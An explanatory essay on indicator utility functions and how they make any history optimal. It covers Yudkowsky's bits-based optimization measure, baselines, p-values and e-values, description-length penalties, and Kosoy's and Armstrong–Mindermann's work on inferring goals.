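# Indicator utility functions that make any trajectory optimal

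## The construction and the measure it exploits

An indicator utility function is a utility function that gives the value one to a chosen outcome, or to every outcome in a chosen set, and the value zero to everything else. Such functions are behind a long-running objection in decision theory and in agent foundations, the study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Take anything a system did, from start to finish. Give that exact course of events utility one and every other course of events utility zero. By that utility function the system has done as well as anything could. The recipe works for a chess champion and equally well for a rock that lay in a field all afternoon, so a person who hears that some system "maximizes a utility function" seems to have learned nothing about it. A similar recipe gives top marks to any outcome under a measure that Eliezer Yudkowsky,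 a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, proposed in 2008 for counting optimization in bits. (Optimization here means, roughly, steering events toward outcomes that stand high in some ordering.)

### Outcomes, rankings and utilities

Suppose somebody looks at a hallway lamp at dusk, at midnight and at dawn, and each time it is either on or off. The lamp's condition at one of those moments is a *state*. The whole sequence, for instance on, on, off, is a *history*, which many writers call a trajectory. For an agent that acts on what it observes, the history has to include both its actions and its observations. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) uses "history" for everything the agent has done and observed up to the present step.

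The *outcome space* is the set of all outcomes that count as distinct possibilities, and whoever sets up the problem chooses what to include. For the lamp, it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 members if whole histories count, but only two if just the state at dawn counts. It would have thousands if the observer also recorded the brightness at each visit.

A *ranking* orders outcomes from worse to better and allows ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets two conditions on such an ordering. Completeness requires that, of any two outcomes, at least one is as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. Suppose the household cares most about having light at dusk, uses midnight to break ties, and uses dawn to break any ties that remain. From best to worst, its ranking begins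 with on-on-on, on-on-off and on-off-on, and ends with off-off-off.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for better. Every complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes has a matching utility function, and if only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do. When an agent chooses between gambles, the sizes of the gaps also matter. The standard rule is to compare expected utilities, found by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results. In the Arbital article *Utility function*, an agent has utility 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. It would trade a guaranteed vanilla for a 70 percent chance of chocolate (expected utility 5.6) but not for a 50 percent chance (expected utility 4). Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes no choice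 between gambles, so a utility function is unique only up to positive scaling and shifting.

### The construction

Let $h^*$ be the history that actually happened. Define

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$h^*$ maximizes $u$ because it gets a value of one and no history gets more. This proof uses no fact about the system. Under $u$, $h^*$ ranks first and all other histories tie below it. If the lamp was off, then on, then off, that sequence is the single best history under $u$, whatever the household wanted.

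An agent is coherent if its preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that any record of behavior is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that record above every other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, in a standard class of environments, a version of this construction also works for whole policies, which specify what an agent does after every possible sequence of observations.

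Indicator functions can be reasonable utility functions. For example, a chess player who wants only to win, and considers a draw as bad as a loss, assigns utility 1 to every won game and 0 to all others. Leike and colleagues, who propose training an AI agent on rewards from a model learned from a user's feedback, use an indicator function to argue that a suitable reward function exists. They consider the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends. If this set is not empty, they argue, it is enough to reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to the set. They add that existence is of limited practical help, since the reward model may be unable to represent such a function or may lack the data to learn it.

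The formula is nearly the same as the one for $h^*$, but the favored set is chosen differently. In the training proposal, the set comes from the user's intentions and would be the same whatever the agent went on to do. The construction instead copies the set from the record, so its utility function is *post-hoc*, meaning that somebody chose it after seeing what happened.

### Counting optimization in bits

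The opening example in Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) is a Toyota Corolla. Nearly all arrangements of the car's atoms would not form a vehicle, and most of those that would run would suit a driver less well. The designers therefore hit a very small region of a very large space of possible arrangements, and Yudkowsky proposes measuring optimization by how small that region is.

The calculation starts from the outcome $x$ that occurred and a ranking. Collect every outcome that stands at least as high as $x$; this set is the *target*, $T$. Divide the number of outcomes in the target by the number in the whole outcome space $X$, and take minus the base-two logarithm of the result:

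$$\text{bits} = -\log_2 \frac{|T|}{|X|}$$

Suppose the lamp was on at dusk, on at midnight and off at dawn, which is the household's second-best history out of eight. The target contains on-on-on and on-on-off, which make up 2/8 = 1/4 of the outcome space, so the score is 2 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) use the same numbers to introduce the measure in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. The best history would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because every history is at least as good as the worst one.

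Each further bit halves the target's share, so 20 bits corresponds to about one in a million. The measure uses a logarithm because the shares in realistic cases are tiny. In a follow-up, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines reordering the letters of a book at random until they form a play as good as Shakespeare's, which would take far more than a trillion attempts.

Counting gives every outcome equal weight. That breaks down when the outcome space is infinite, and it is misleading when some outcomes come about much more easily than others. The second form of the measure replaces the share of outcomes with a probability. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the score as the improbability of the event when nothing is optimizing, and this requires a *baseline*: the probabilities that outcomes would have in that situation. Writing $p(y)$ for the baseline probability of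 outcome $y$,

$$\text{bits} = -\log_2 \sum_{y \in T} p(y)$$

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel take the baseline to be one's beliefs about what happens if the agent does not act or takes some default action. A measurement of 2 bits then means that, under those beliefs, an outcome at least this good had a one in four chance.

The two forms agree if the baseline makes all outcomes equally likely, but otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose the lamp has a loose wire and, when nobody touches it, is on with probability 1/4 at each of the three moments, independently. The household's target for on-on-off amounts to "on at dusk and on at midnight", which now has baseline probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The score rises from 2 bits to 4, although neither the lamp's behavior nor what the household wanted has changed.

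Both forms use only the ranking. Scoring a plan rather than a result requires utilities, and Yudkowsky suggests asking what share of all possible plans would have equal or greater expected utility. The two scores can easily disagree. If someone stakes their savings on a single roulette number and wins, few other results would be as good, but most other plans would have had higher expected utility.

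### Two claims

Under the construction's ranking, the measure's target has one member, because the top tier contains only $h^*$. With eight equally likely histories, whichever one occurred scores 3 bits, the maximum. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, presents this as a paradox for any such measure, because if every ordering of states is admissible, one could describe any trajectory as optimizing strongly toward whatever state it ended in. In a continuous system, where a single state typically has probability zero, the score would be infinite. Altair mentions in a footnote, but does not address, an analogous paradox in expected utility theory, in which one credits an agent with a utility function that the actual outcome happened to satisfy perfectly.

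People often confuse the claim that a history maximizes some utility function with the claim that it shows a large amount of optimization. The lamp example shows that neither claim implies the other. The table gives scores in bits for three histories, under the household's ranking and under the post-hoc ranking that puts the actual history alone on top.

| History | Household's ranking, equal baseline | Household's ranking, loose wire | Post-hoc ranking, equal baseline | Post-hoc ranking, loose wire |
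|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| on, on, off | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.4 |
| off, off, off | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |

Every history in the table maximizes the utility function that goes with its own post-hoc ranking. With the loose wire, however, an untouched lamp has a 27/64 chance of staying dark all night, so off-off-off (bottom right) scores only 1.2 bits even under a ranking designed for it. No other ranking could give it a higher score, because the target always includes the history that occurred and so is always at least as probable as that history.

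A constant utility function widens the gap further. Wentworth (2024) observes in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* that if all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal. By the same reasoning, if the household did not care about the lamp, all eight histories would maximize its utility function. They would also all score zero, because when every outcome ties, the target is the entire outcome space.

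Conversely, an outcome can score many bits without being the best. Yudkowsky's example is the Corolla, which is certainly optimized but not optimal, because a small fraction of possible designs would be faster, safer and more efficient. Similarly, the tenth-best of a million equally likely outcomes scores about 16.6 bits.

The second claim is also incomplete. A number of bits describes an outcome relative to a ranking and a baseline, and "a large amount of optimization" leaves out both. Once they are specified, the post-hoc score is simple arithmetic, and off-on-off scores 3 bits relative to a ranking that puts it alone at the top. Yudkowsky treats a highly optimized event as strong evidence that some optimizing process produced it, but a ranking copied from the event cannot support that inference, because a process with no aim would have received the same score.

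The economist Robin Hanson raised the problem in the comments on *Optimization*. He wrote that one might explain any behavior as optimizing some preferences unless one starts with a fairly narrow view of which preferences are likely, though this seemed to cause little trouble in practice. The reply was that talking about a system's preferences is worthwhile when it yields predictions in advance, or at least makes some outcomes more surprising than others.

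Even if the ranking was fixed beforehand, a high score is only part of the case for an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the score to a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if chance alone is at work. To judge whether an optimizer was present, one also needs the probability of the result if one was present. If any optimizer in the situation would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. This objection seems right.

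The first claim follows almost immediately if whole histories count as outcomes and any utility function over them is allowed. The second depends on how finely one divides the outcomes, which baseline one uses, and whether the ranking came before or after the result. The exact assumptions needed for either claim to hold of a given history still have to be specified.

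## Thirty coin flips: why every result gets the top score

Yudkowsky raised the problem himself in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If thirty coin flips give a random-looking string, how does anybody know that no mind wanted exactly that string? He replies that stating what a mind wants should shorten the message needed to describe what happens afterwards, and if it doesn't, talking about a mind has no predictive benefit. This reply counts the length of the target's description against the claim that a mind wanted it. This section first looks at how the score behaves without that penalty.

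Here is a string with 15 heads, in groups of ten: HTTHHTHTTT HHHTHTHTTH HTHTTHHTHT. A fair coin makes all 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible strings equally likely. If more heads is better, the target for this string contains every string with at least 15 heads. That is 614,429,672 strings, or 57.2 percent of the total, so the score is about 0.8 bits. With the same coin and the same flips, the indicator utility function for this string shrinks the target to that string alone, and the score becomes −log₂(1/2³⁰) = 30 bits.

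Lower scores are just as easy to get, but nobody can report more than 30 bits. To report 20 bits, someone can put this string in a top tier with any 1,023 others, since 1,024 strings out of 2³⁰ is one in 2²⁰. They can also report zero by declaring all strings equally good.

### The ceiling

The lamp's scores obeyed the same limit, and a short proof covers every case. Let $P$ be the baseline, $x$ the outcome that occurred, and $T$ the target that some ranking assigns to $x$. Since $T$ always contains $x$,

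$$P(T) = P(x) + P(T \setminus \{x\}) \ge P(x), \quad\text{so}\quad -\log_2 P(T) \le -\log_2 P(x).$$

The indicator utility function for $x$ has $T = \{x\}$, which turns the inequality into an equality. So $-\log_2 P(x)$ is the highest score that any ranking can give to $x$, and the construction always reaches it. (This assumes that $P(x)$ is above zero, which is usually false for a continuous outcome.)

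An ordinary ranking can also give the maximum score, so that score is not a sign that somebody cheated. Under "more heads is better", thirty heads in a row score 30 bits because no other sequence ranks as high.

The ceiling also limits the score that real effort can earn. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from coming up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of machinery that collects a star's energy, to power an endless search for evidence that it was tricked. Its score is slightly less than one bit, because the coin would have failed to come up heads about half the time without any interference. If "heads" and "not heads" are the only outcomes that count, no other ranking could give the AI a higher score.

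Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* has the same formula in a footnote, for a state that ranks highest in its ordering. Altair adds that the score is likely to be large, because the probability of any one state is only one term among many. This is usually true, but it depends on the baseline.

### A coin that favors heads

Suppose the coin is known to land heads 90 percent of the time, and the baseline takes this into account. Thirty heads in a row now have probability 0.9³⁰, a little over 4 percent, and the indicator for that string gives it −30 × log₂ 0.9, or about 4.6 bits. Thirty tails have probability 0.1³⁰, and their indicator gives them about 99.7 bits. The most likely number of heads is 27, and a particular string with 27 heads and 3 tails gets about 14.1 bits from its own indicator.

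People who say that the construction makes any outcome "maximally optimized" could mean two things. They could mean that the outcome gets the highest score *that outcome* can get, which is true of all three strings, or that it gets the highest score any outcome can get, which is true only of the string of thirty tails. The two meanings coincide when every outcome is equally likely, which is probably why they are easy to confuse. With the uneven coin, the two highest scores differ by more than 95 bits for the string of thirty heads.

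More precisely, every result gets *its own* top score, which depends only on how improbable the result was under the baseline and not on any fact about aims.

The average makes this plainer. If nothing is optimizing and an observer builds a fresh indicator after every run, the expected score is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\bigl(-\log_2 P(x)\bigr).$$

This is the Shannon entropy of the baseline, the standard measure of how uncertain a random outcome is. For thirty fair flips it is 30 bits. For the coin that favors heads it is about 0.469 bits a flip, or 14.1 bits for all thirty. Anyone could calculate both figures before the first flip. They also grow with the number of flips, so 3,000 fair flips score 3,000 bits whatever the results.

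### Picking the ranking first

High scores are rare if somebody fixes the ranking before the flips. For any number $b$, the baseline probability of scoring $b$ bits or more is at most $2^{-b}$, so a score of 10 bits or more should occur by chance no more than once in 1,024 runs.

The proof is short when there are finitely many outcomes. Let $A$ be the set of outcomes that score at least $b$ bits. If $A$ is empty, its probability is zero, so the bound holds. Otherwise, let $w$ be a lowest-ranked member of $A$. Everything in $A$ is at least as good as $w$, so $A$ lies inside the target for $w$. Since $w$ scores at least $b$ bits, its target has probability at most $2^{-b}$, and therefore so does $A$.

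The argument needs one ranking for all outcomes. Under the post-hoc construction, each outcome has its own ranking, and the target for $w$ contains only $w$, so it no longer covers the rest of $A$. The guarantee then fails. With a fair coin, a score of 30 bits should occur with probability of about one in a billion, but the construction produces it every time. With the coin that favors heads, the chance of scoring 14 bits or more should be at most one in 16,384, but the post-hoc score reaches 14 bits whenever there are three or more tails, which happens in about 59 percent of runs.

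Averages diverge in the same way. The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve that gives its chance of exceeding each level. For a ranking that comes before the flips, this curve lies on or below $2^{-b}$, so the average score is at most

$$\int_0^\infty 2^{-b}\,db = \frac{1}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44 \text{ bits}$$

however many outcomes there are. Under "more heads is better", thirty fair flips average about 1.2 bits. The post-hoc average is 30.

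Probability theorists have long known that improbability alone proves little. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) reports that after the Second World War some authors began to use the name "Cournot's principle" for the idea that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Without the condition that the event be singled out in advance, the principle is false, because thirty coin flips always produce a sequence that had a probability of about one in a billion.

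Gurevich and Passmore (2011) argue in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* that the ranking does not have to be chosen before the flips. If one of them draws the king of spades from a deck, nobody is surprised. If he had announced the card beforehand, an onlooker would suspect a magic trick. But the onlooker should be just as suspicious if the other man names the card *after* the draw, apparently without having learned anything about it. The choice of event only has to be independent of the result. The proof above supports them, since it holds separately for each ranking that somebody might have picked. If the pick is independent of the flips, the guarantee holds no matter when the pick is made.

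Gurevich and Passmore's lottery example shows how badly the post-hoc score can mislead. John runs a state lottery that sells over ten million tickets, and his wife Donna wins with one of her three. John protests that someone had to win and that a stranger's chance would have been about as small. If we assume ten million tickets, the indicator for "Donna wins" scores 21.7 bits. A stranger with a single ticket would have scored 23.3, and nobody would have complained. John's defense is therefore quite good against the post-hoc score, but it fails against the event that Gurevich and Passmore use instead, that the winner is a close relative or friend of the organizer. Suppose such people hold 100 tickets between them. The score drops to 16.6 bits, but chance would rarely produce a score that high for this event, because a suspicious citizen could have written it down before the draw.

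A ranking can also be chosen partly in hindsight. Suppose someone intends to score the flips by heads or by tails, and will decide which after looking. Under "more heads is better", 20 heads score 4.3 bits, and a fair coin does at least that well 4.9 percent of the time. Twenty tails would now do equally well, so the chance of scoring at least 4.3 bits doubles to 9.9 percent. In general, a person who picks the best of $K$ rankings after the event reaches $b$ bits with probability at most $K \times 2^{-b}$. Subtracting $\log_2 K$ bits from the score is therefore enough to correct for the choice. The correction is one bit for heads or tails, and 30 bits for a free choice among all the indicators, which is the entire score. A finer correction subtracts the length of each target's description. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* proves a similar limit for this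 method: the chance of compressing fair flips by more than $k$ bits is below $2^{-k}$.

A ranking copied from one record is also harmless when applied to a different record. Yudkowsky's post suggests something like this for a mind with unknown preferences: use part of the evidence to infer what the mind wants, use more to infer how powerful it is, and then predict what happens next. The improvement in prediction has to be large enough to justify supposing that there is a mind at all. With the coin, one could rank the *next* thirty flips by how many match the first thirty, position by position. A fair coin would typically match about 15 and score about 0.8 bits. If all thirty matched, the score would again be 30 bits, but this time it would be a good reason to examine the coin.

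### The comparison with p-values

One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed a likeness to a p-value, which is exact if the ranking is picked in advance. If the null hypothesis is that nothing is optimizing, and higher-ranked outcomes count as more extreme, then the baseline probability of the target is the p-value and the score is minus its base-two logarithm.

Statisticians also use this logarithm. *Valid P-Values Behave Exactly as They Should* (2019) calls it the S-value and recommends it as a measure of the information against a hypothesis. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, explain it as the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would be equally surprising. The conventional p-value threshold of 0.05 is 4.3 bits, slightly more than four heads in a row, and a result of twenty heads in thirty flips just passes it.

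Rafi and Greenland also warn against describing the S-value as the information that the data supply against a hypothesis. An S-value comes from one test with its own background assumptions, and another test of the same data will usually give a different number. The same warning applies to optimization scores, which depend on the baseline. For example, 27 heads in thirty flips score 17.9 bits under "more heads is better" if the baseline is a fair coin, but 0.6 bits if it is the coin that favors heads.

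The commenter objected that the evidence lies instead in the ratio between the result's probabilities with and without an optimizer. This is easy to test with the coin. Suppose the alternative to a fair coin is one that somebody has loaded to land heads 90 percent of the time, and that more heads are better.

| Heads in 30 flips | Score, ranking picked in advance | Score, post-hoc indicator | Loaded coin against fair coin |
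|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.8 | 30 | 4.5 million to 1 for fair |
| 20 | 4.3 | 30 | 77 to 1 for fair |
| 22 | 7.0 | 30 | about even |
| 25 | 12.6 | 30 | 771 to 1 for loaded |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 46 million to 1 for loaded |

The complaint holds up. Twenty heads would count as significant at the usual threshold, and yet they favor the fair coin by 77 to 1, because a coin loaded that heavily would almost never produce so few. At 7 bits, a result that chance matches less than once in a hundred runs, the evidence is roughly neutral. (A more gently loaded coin would do better with 20 heads, so the score also leaves open *which* optimizer one ought to have in mind.)

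The commenter allowed that the score might work as evidence if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. This is right, once a fixed number of bits is subtracted from the score. Suppose an optimizer could land anywhere from 0 to 30 bits with equal probability, and the ranking has no ties. By chance, each extra bit is half as likely as the one before. Chance and the optimizer then explain a score of about 4.4 bits equally well, and every bit above that doubles the odds in favor of the optimizer.

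The complaint also depends on how much the observer knows. In the commenter's example, the result scored 10 bits and any optimizer would have scored 100. An observer who knows only that the result was at least 10 bits should multiply the odds of an optimizer by 1,024, since an optimizer was certain to get that far, but one who knows it was exactly 10 bits should rule an optimizer out. The score reflects only that the result was at least 10 bits, although whoever calculated it must have known the exact figure.

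This counts against Yudkowsky's remark that the quantity "plugs directly into Bayesian updating". It is a weaker objection to using the score as a description, because a 10-bit outcome is in the best 1,024th of the possibilities whether or not an optimizer produced it.

Even when people choose the ranking in advance, they can still look at the score before deciding what threshold it had to pass. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee for p-values covers only thresholds set before the data come in. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, shows that if the threshold may depend on the data, the reciprocal of the p-value has to be an e-value. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a nonnegative test statistic whose expected value is at most one under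 the hypothesis being tested. A score of $s$ bits corresponds to a p-value of $2^{-s}$, whose reciprocal is $2^s$. With thirty fair flips and "more heads is better", the average of $2^s$ is about 11, so optimization scores fail the condition even when the ranking was chosen before the flips.

The ratio the commenter asked for passes this test. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability of $x$ if a particular optimizer is at work. The average of $Q(x)/P(x)$ under the baseline is the sum of $P(x) \times Q(x)/P(x)$ over all outcomes. This simplifies to the sum of $Q(x)$, which is one. An analyst who has already settled on $Q$ can therefore look at the flips before choosing a threshold.

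But the analyst must choose $Q$ before seeing the result. Someone who has already seen the string can propose an optimizer that was bound to produce it. That optimizer gives the string a probability of one, so the ratio is $1/P(x)$, or 2³⁰ to 1 against the fair coin. In bits this is $-\log_2 P(x)$, the same maximum as before. If the analyst makes up a new $Q$ for every result, the average ratio rises from one to 2³⁰, the number of possible strings. So the commenter's ratio is better evidence than a p-value, but it is just as unreliable when the hypothesis is chosen after the result. The prior probability of such an optimizer can still correct for this. If one spreads belief evenly over all 2³⁰ of them, the factor of 2³⁰ cancels, and the flips don't change the overall odds.

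## Twenty heads in a row: charging for the description of the target

Suppose one coin comes up heads twenty times in a row, and another gives HTTHHTTHTH HHTTHTTTHT. A fair coin produces each string with probability one in 1,048,576, so each scores 20 bits under its own indicator. Yet most people would suspect that the first coin is biased, but not the second. Altair's *Draft* uses this example to resolve the paradox about optimization measures, on the view that probability theory has already solved a nearly identical problem.

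The suspicion depends on a rival hypothesis. An observer who sees twenty heads immediately thinks of a coin that always lands heads, and Bayes' rule compares it with a fair coin:

$$\frac{P(\text{rigged} \mid \text{20 heads})}{P(\text{fair} \mid \text{20 heads})} = \frac{P(\text{rigged})}{P(\text{fair})} \times \frac{1}{2^{-20}}$$

Altair, who can't recall ever meeting an unfair coin, gives the rigged one a very small prior probability. If we take one in 10,000, the odds after twenty heads are about 105 to 1 that the coin is rigged. (A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time would also give twenty heads in 12 percent of runs, and Altair leaves some probability for hypotheses like that.)

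Altair applies the correction from the end of the previous section to a coin that was bound to produce HTTHHTTHTH HHTTHTTTHT, giving it a prior small enough to cancel its advantage. The arithmetic supports this for nearly every string, because prior probabilities can't add up to more than one. At most 10,000 strings can each have a dedicated coin with a prior of one in 10,000 or more. That is less than 1 percent of the strings, and more than half must have coins with priors below one in 500,000.

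Altair carries this over to optimization. If a system ends in a state that looks special, a mechanism that steers toward such states explains the result far better than chance does. If the state looks random, some conceivable mechanism would have aimed at exactly that state, but its prior is tiny. This leaves the question of what makes a state special. Altair's answer is that it has a short description, and the standard way to make this precise is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints an object and then stops. Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, write it as

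$$K_U(x) = \min_p \{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. A thousand heads have low complexity because a short loop prints them. So do the first thousand binary digits of π, although few people would recognize them. A typical string of a thousand flips has no program much shorter than itself. Altair proposes to treat every program as a hypothesis about the flips and to give shorter programs more prior probability.

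### Subtracting the cost

The same idea can be applied to the optimization score by subtracting the number of bits needed to describe the ranking from the score in bits. For example, suppose somebody draws up a codebook before twenty coin flips. Sixteen rankings, such as "all heads is best", "more heads is better" and "more switches between heads and tails is better", each get a five-bit codeword (a 0 followed by four more bits). The indicator of each possible string gets a 21-bit codeword (a 1 followed by the string itself).

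| Result of 20 flips | Ranking | Score | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 heads | all heads is best | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| heads and tails alternate throughout | more switches is better | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| 18 heads | more heads is better | 12.3 | 5 | 7.3 |
| 15 heads | more heads is better | 5.6 | 5 | 0.6 |
| HTTHHTTHTH HHTTHTTTHT | indicator for this string | 20 | 21 | −1 |

The indicator for the random-looking string still scores 20 bits, but describing the string takes 21 bits, 20 for the string itself and one for a marker showing that a string follows.

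Statisticians use the same remedy against overfitting. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out that for any *n* points there is a polynomial of degree *n* − 1 that passes through all of them but typically predicts new points badly. The tutorial's basic method therefore picks the hypothesis that minimizes the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the number needed to describe the data with its help. An indicator utility function is a lot like that polynomial, in that it fits any record perfectly because its definition contains a copy of that record.

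### Why the charge works

The previous section showed that a ranking fixed in advance scores $b$ bits or more with probability at most $2^{-b}$. The charge extends this guarantee to a ranking that somebody picks after seeing the outcome, provided the codebook was fixed beforehand.

The codebook has to be prefix-free, which means that no codeword is the beginning of another. Write $\ell(r)$ for the length of the codeword for ranking $r$. Kraft's inequality, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses to connect codes with probabilities, then gives

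$$\sum_r 2^{-\ell(r)} \le 1.$$

A sequence of random bits begins with a particular codeword of length $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. It can't begin with two different codewords, because the shorter one would then be the beginning of the longer. So these probabilities add up to at most one. In the codebook above, the sixteen short entries contribute 16/32 and the strings contribute $2^{20}/2^{21}$, for a total of exactly one.

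Now fix a baseline. To net $c$ bits, ranking $r$ has to score at least $c + \ell(r)$ bits, and by the guarantee it does so with probability at most $2^{-c-\ell(r)}$. The chance that at least one ranking succeeds is no more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so

$$P(\text{some ranking nets at least } c \text{ bits}) \le \sum_r 2^{-c-\ell(r)} = 2^{-c}\sum_r 2^{-\ell(r)} \le 2^{-c}.$$

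For example, 18 heads net about 7.3 bits. With a fair coin, the chance that *any* of the codebook's million or so rankings would net that much is at most one in 155. This bound holds even though the analyst chose "more heads is better" after looking at the flips. An analyst who always picks the highest-scoring ranking nets at most 1.44 bits on average, compared with 20 bits if description length were not subtracted.

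The subtraction is also Altair's Bayesian calculation in logarithms. Suppose the prior probability that something is aiming at all is $q$, and the probability that it then aims at target $T$ is $2^{-\ell(T)}$. Suppose too that it always hits $T$ but leaves the relative probabilities inside $T$ as they were. An outcome in the target is then $1/P(T)$ times as probable as it would be by chance, and $1/P(T)$ is 2 raised to the score. The odds that something was aiming at $T$ come out at roughly

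$$q \times 2^{\,\text{score} - \ell(T)}.$$

Each net bit doubles the odds. With $q$ at one in 1,000, the 15 net bits for twenty heads give odds of about 33 to 1. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) derives the general rule from Bayes' rule by basing each hypothesis's prior on its complexity.

This version is slightly stricter than the $2^{-c}$ bound. Describing a target like "at least 18 heads" requires specifying both a ranking and a threshold. There are 21 possible thresholds, so a code that treats them equally uses about 4.4 bits to specify one, leaving a net of only 2.9 bits for 18 heads.

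### Priors over preferences

Hanson's 2008 remark about the need for a narrow prior over preferences already contains most of this reply. The converse of Kraft's inequality implies that any probability distribution defines a code that gives an item of probability $q$ a codeword of about $-\log_2 q$ bits. A prior over preferences is therefore equivalent to an assignment of code lengths to rankings. If one household in eight wants its hallway lit at dusk, that preference gets a three-bit codeword, however long a program defining "hallway" would have to be.

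In a reply to Hanson in the comments on *Optimization*, Yudkowsky says that a Bayesian will come to believe a system is optimizing in the same circumstances in which someone trying to send the shortest possible message would include the system's preferences in it. He adds that the problem rarely matters in practice, because most things that people find it useful to call optimizers have preferences that persist across many observations, and things of the same class, such as humans, often want similar things.

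Stable preferences matter because an observer subtracts the length of their description only once. Suppose the coin that gave HTTHHTTHTH HHTTHTTTHT gives the same string on its next twenty flips. The two runs together score 40 bits under the ranking that puts this string first both times. Naming the string takes 21 bits, and an instruction to use it twice might take three more, which leaves 16 bits.

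In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky calls the evidence that remains after subtracting the penalties for supposing an optimizer, inferring its target and inferring its power "epistemic profit". In the calculation above, $q$ corresponds to the first penalty, the ranking to the second and the threshold to the third.

### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents for AI alignment, applies the charge to policies. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, begins from the familiar difficulty that one can credit any policy with a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. The proposed measure of how agentic a policy $\pi$ is, called ADAM, is

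$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\Bigl(\min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U,M)\Bigr).$$

Here $U$ is a utility function and $M$ is a universal computer that fixes prior beliefs about the environment. The minimum runs over all policies $\pi'$ that achieve at least as much expected utility as $\pi$, so the first term is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as $\pi$. The second term is the length of the description of $U$. A policy gets a high value if $U$ has a short description but matching the policy's expected utility takes a long program.

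The contrived utility function fails this test. Specifying it requires specifying $\pi$, so the second term is about $K(\pi)$. The first term is at most $K(\pi)$, because $\pi$ does as well as itself. The difference is therefore at most about zero.

One of Kosoy's variants, $g'$, replaces the first term with the negative logarithm of the probability that a random policy would do at least as well, where shorter policies are more probable. This is Yudkowsky's measure with policies as outcomes, minus a penalty for the description of the target, and the $2^{-c}$ bound also holds for it. Kosoy slightly prefers $g$, and it is an open problem whether the two always agree up to a constant.

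A weakness of $g$ is that a program can be simple and still optimize well. A program that tries every plan and carries out the best one according to $U$ is only longer than $U$ by a fixed amount, the length of the search routine. Its score for $U$ therefore can't exceed that fixed amount, however good the plans are. Kosoy calls the definition tentative and expects to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also accounts for computing resources. This should help, because an exhaustive search is short to write but extremely slow to run.

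Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about simplicity. They want to split a person's policy into a reward function and a *planner*, the possibly biased procedure that turns rewards into actions. One such split is the indicator construction again. Its reward is one for the action the policy takes and zero for any other, and its planner picks the action with the largest immediate reward. Any split that fits the policy contains enough information to reproduce it, so no split can be much simpler than the policy. The indicator split is about as simple as the policy, while a reasonable account of the person's wants and biases, they argue, takes longer to describe. In the terms used here, the indicator nets roughly zero, which is still the highest score if every sensible account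 nets less.

Kosoy disagrees, apparently because the two sides treat the planner differently. Armstrong and Mindermann let it vary, so they can reverse both the reward and the planner and get a similarly complex account in which the person is trying to fail. Kosoy's formula is built on the assumption that agents try to maximize their utility. Under the reversed utility function, almost any short policy would do as well as the person does, so the first term drops sharply. But Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that behavior alone cannot show what a person is trying to do without some assumption about the planner or the reward, and Kosoy's assumption that agents maximize seems to be one of these.

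Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure a policy's goal-directedness without picking a single goal. They take the ratio between the probability of drawing the policy at random and the probability of getting it by drawing a random reward function and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. An indicator that fits the policy perfectly hardly affects this ratio, because it is one of a great many reward functions. They draw rewards uniformly, or give reward to only a few states or transitions, and mention a prior that favors simple rewards as an alternative.

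### Are the best outcomes simple?

The reply assumes that real targets have short descriptions. Altair offers a physical reason for this. If an optimizer is part of the system and stores its ranking inside itself, the ranking must take up much less room than a full state of the system. That is a fair point for most optimizers, though the ranking could still take up an enormous number of bits.

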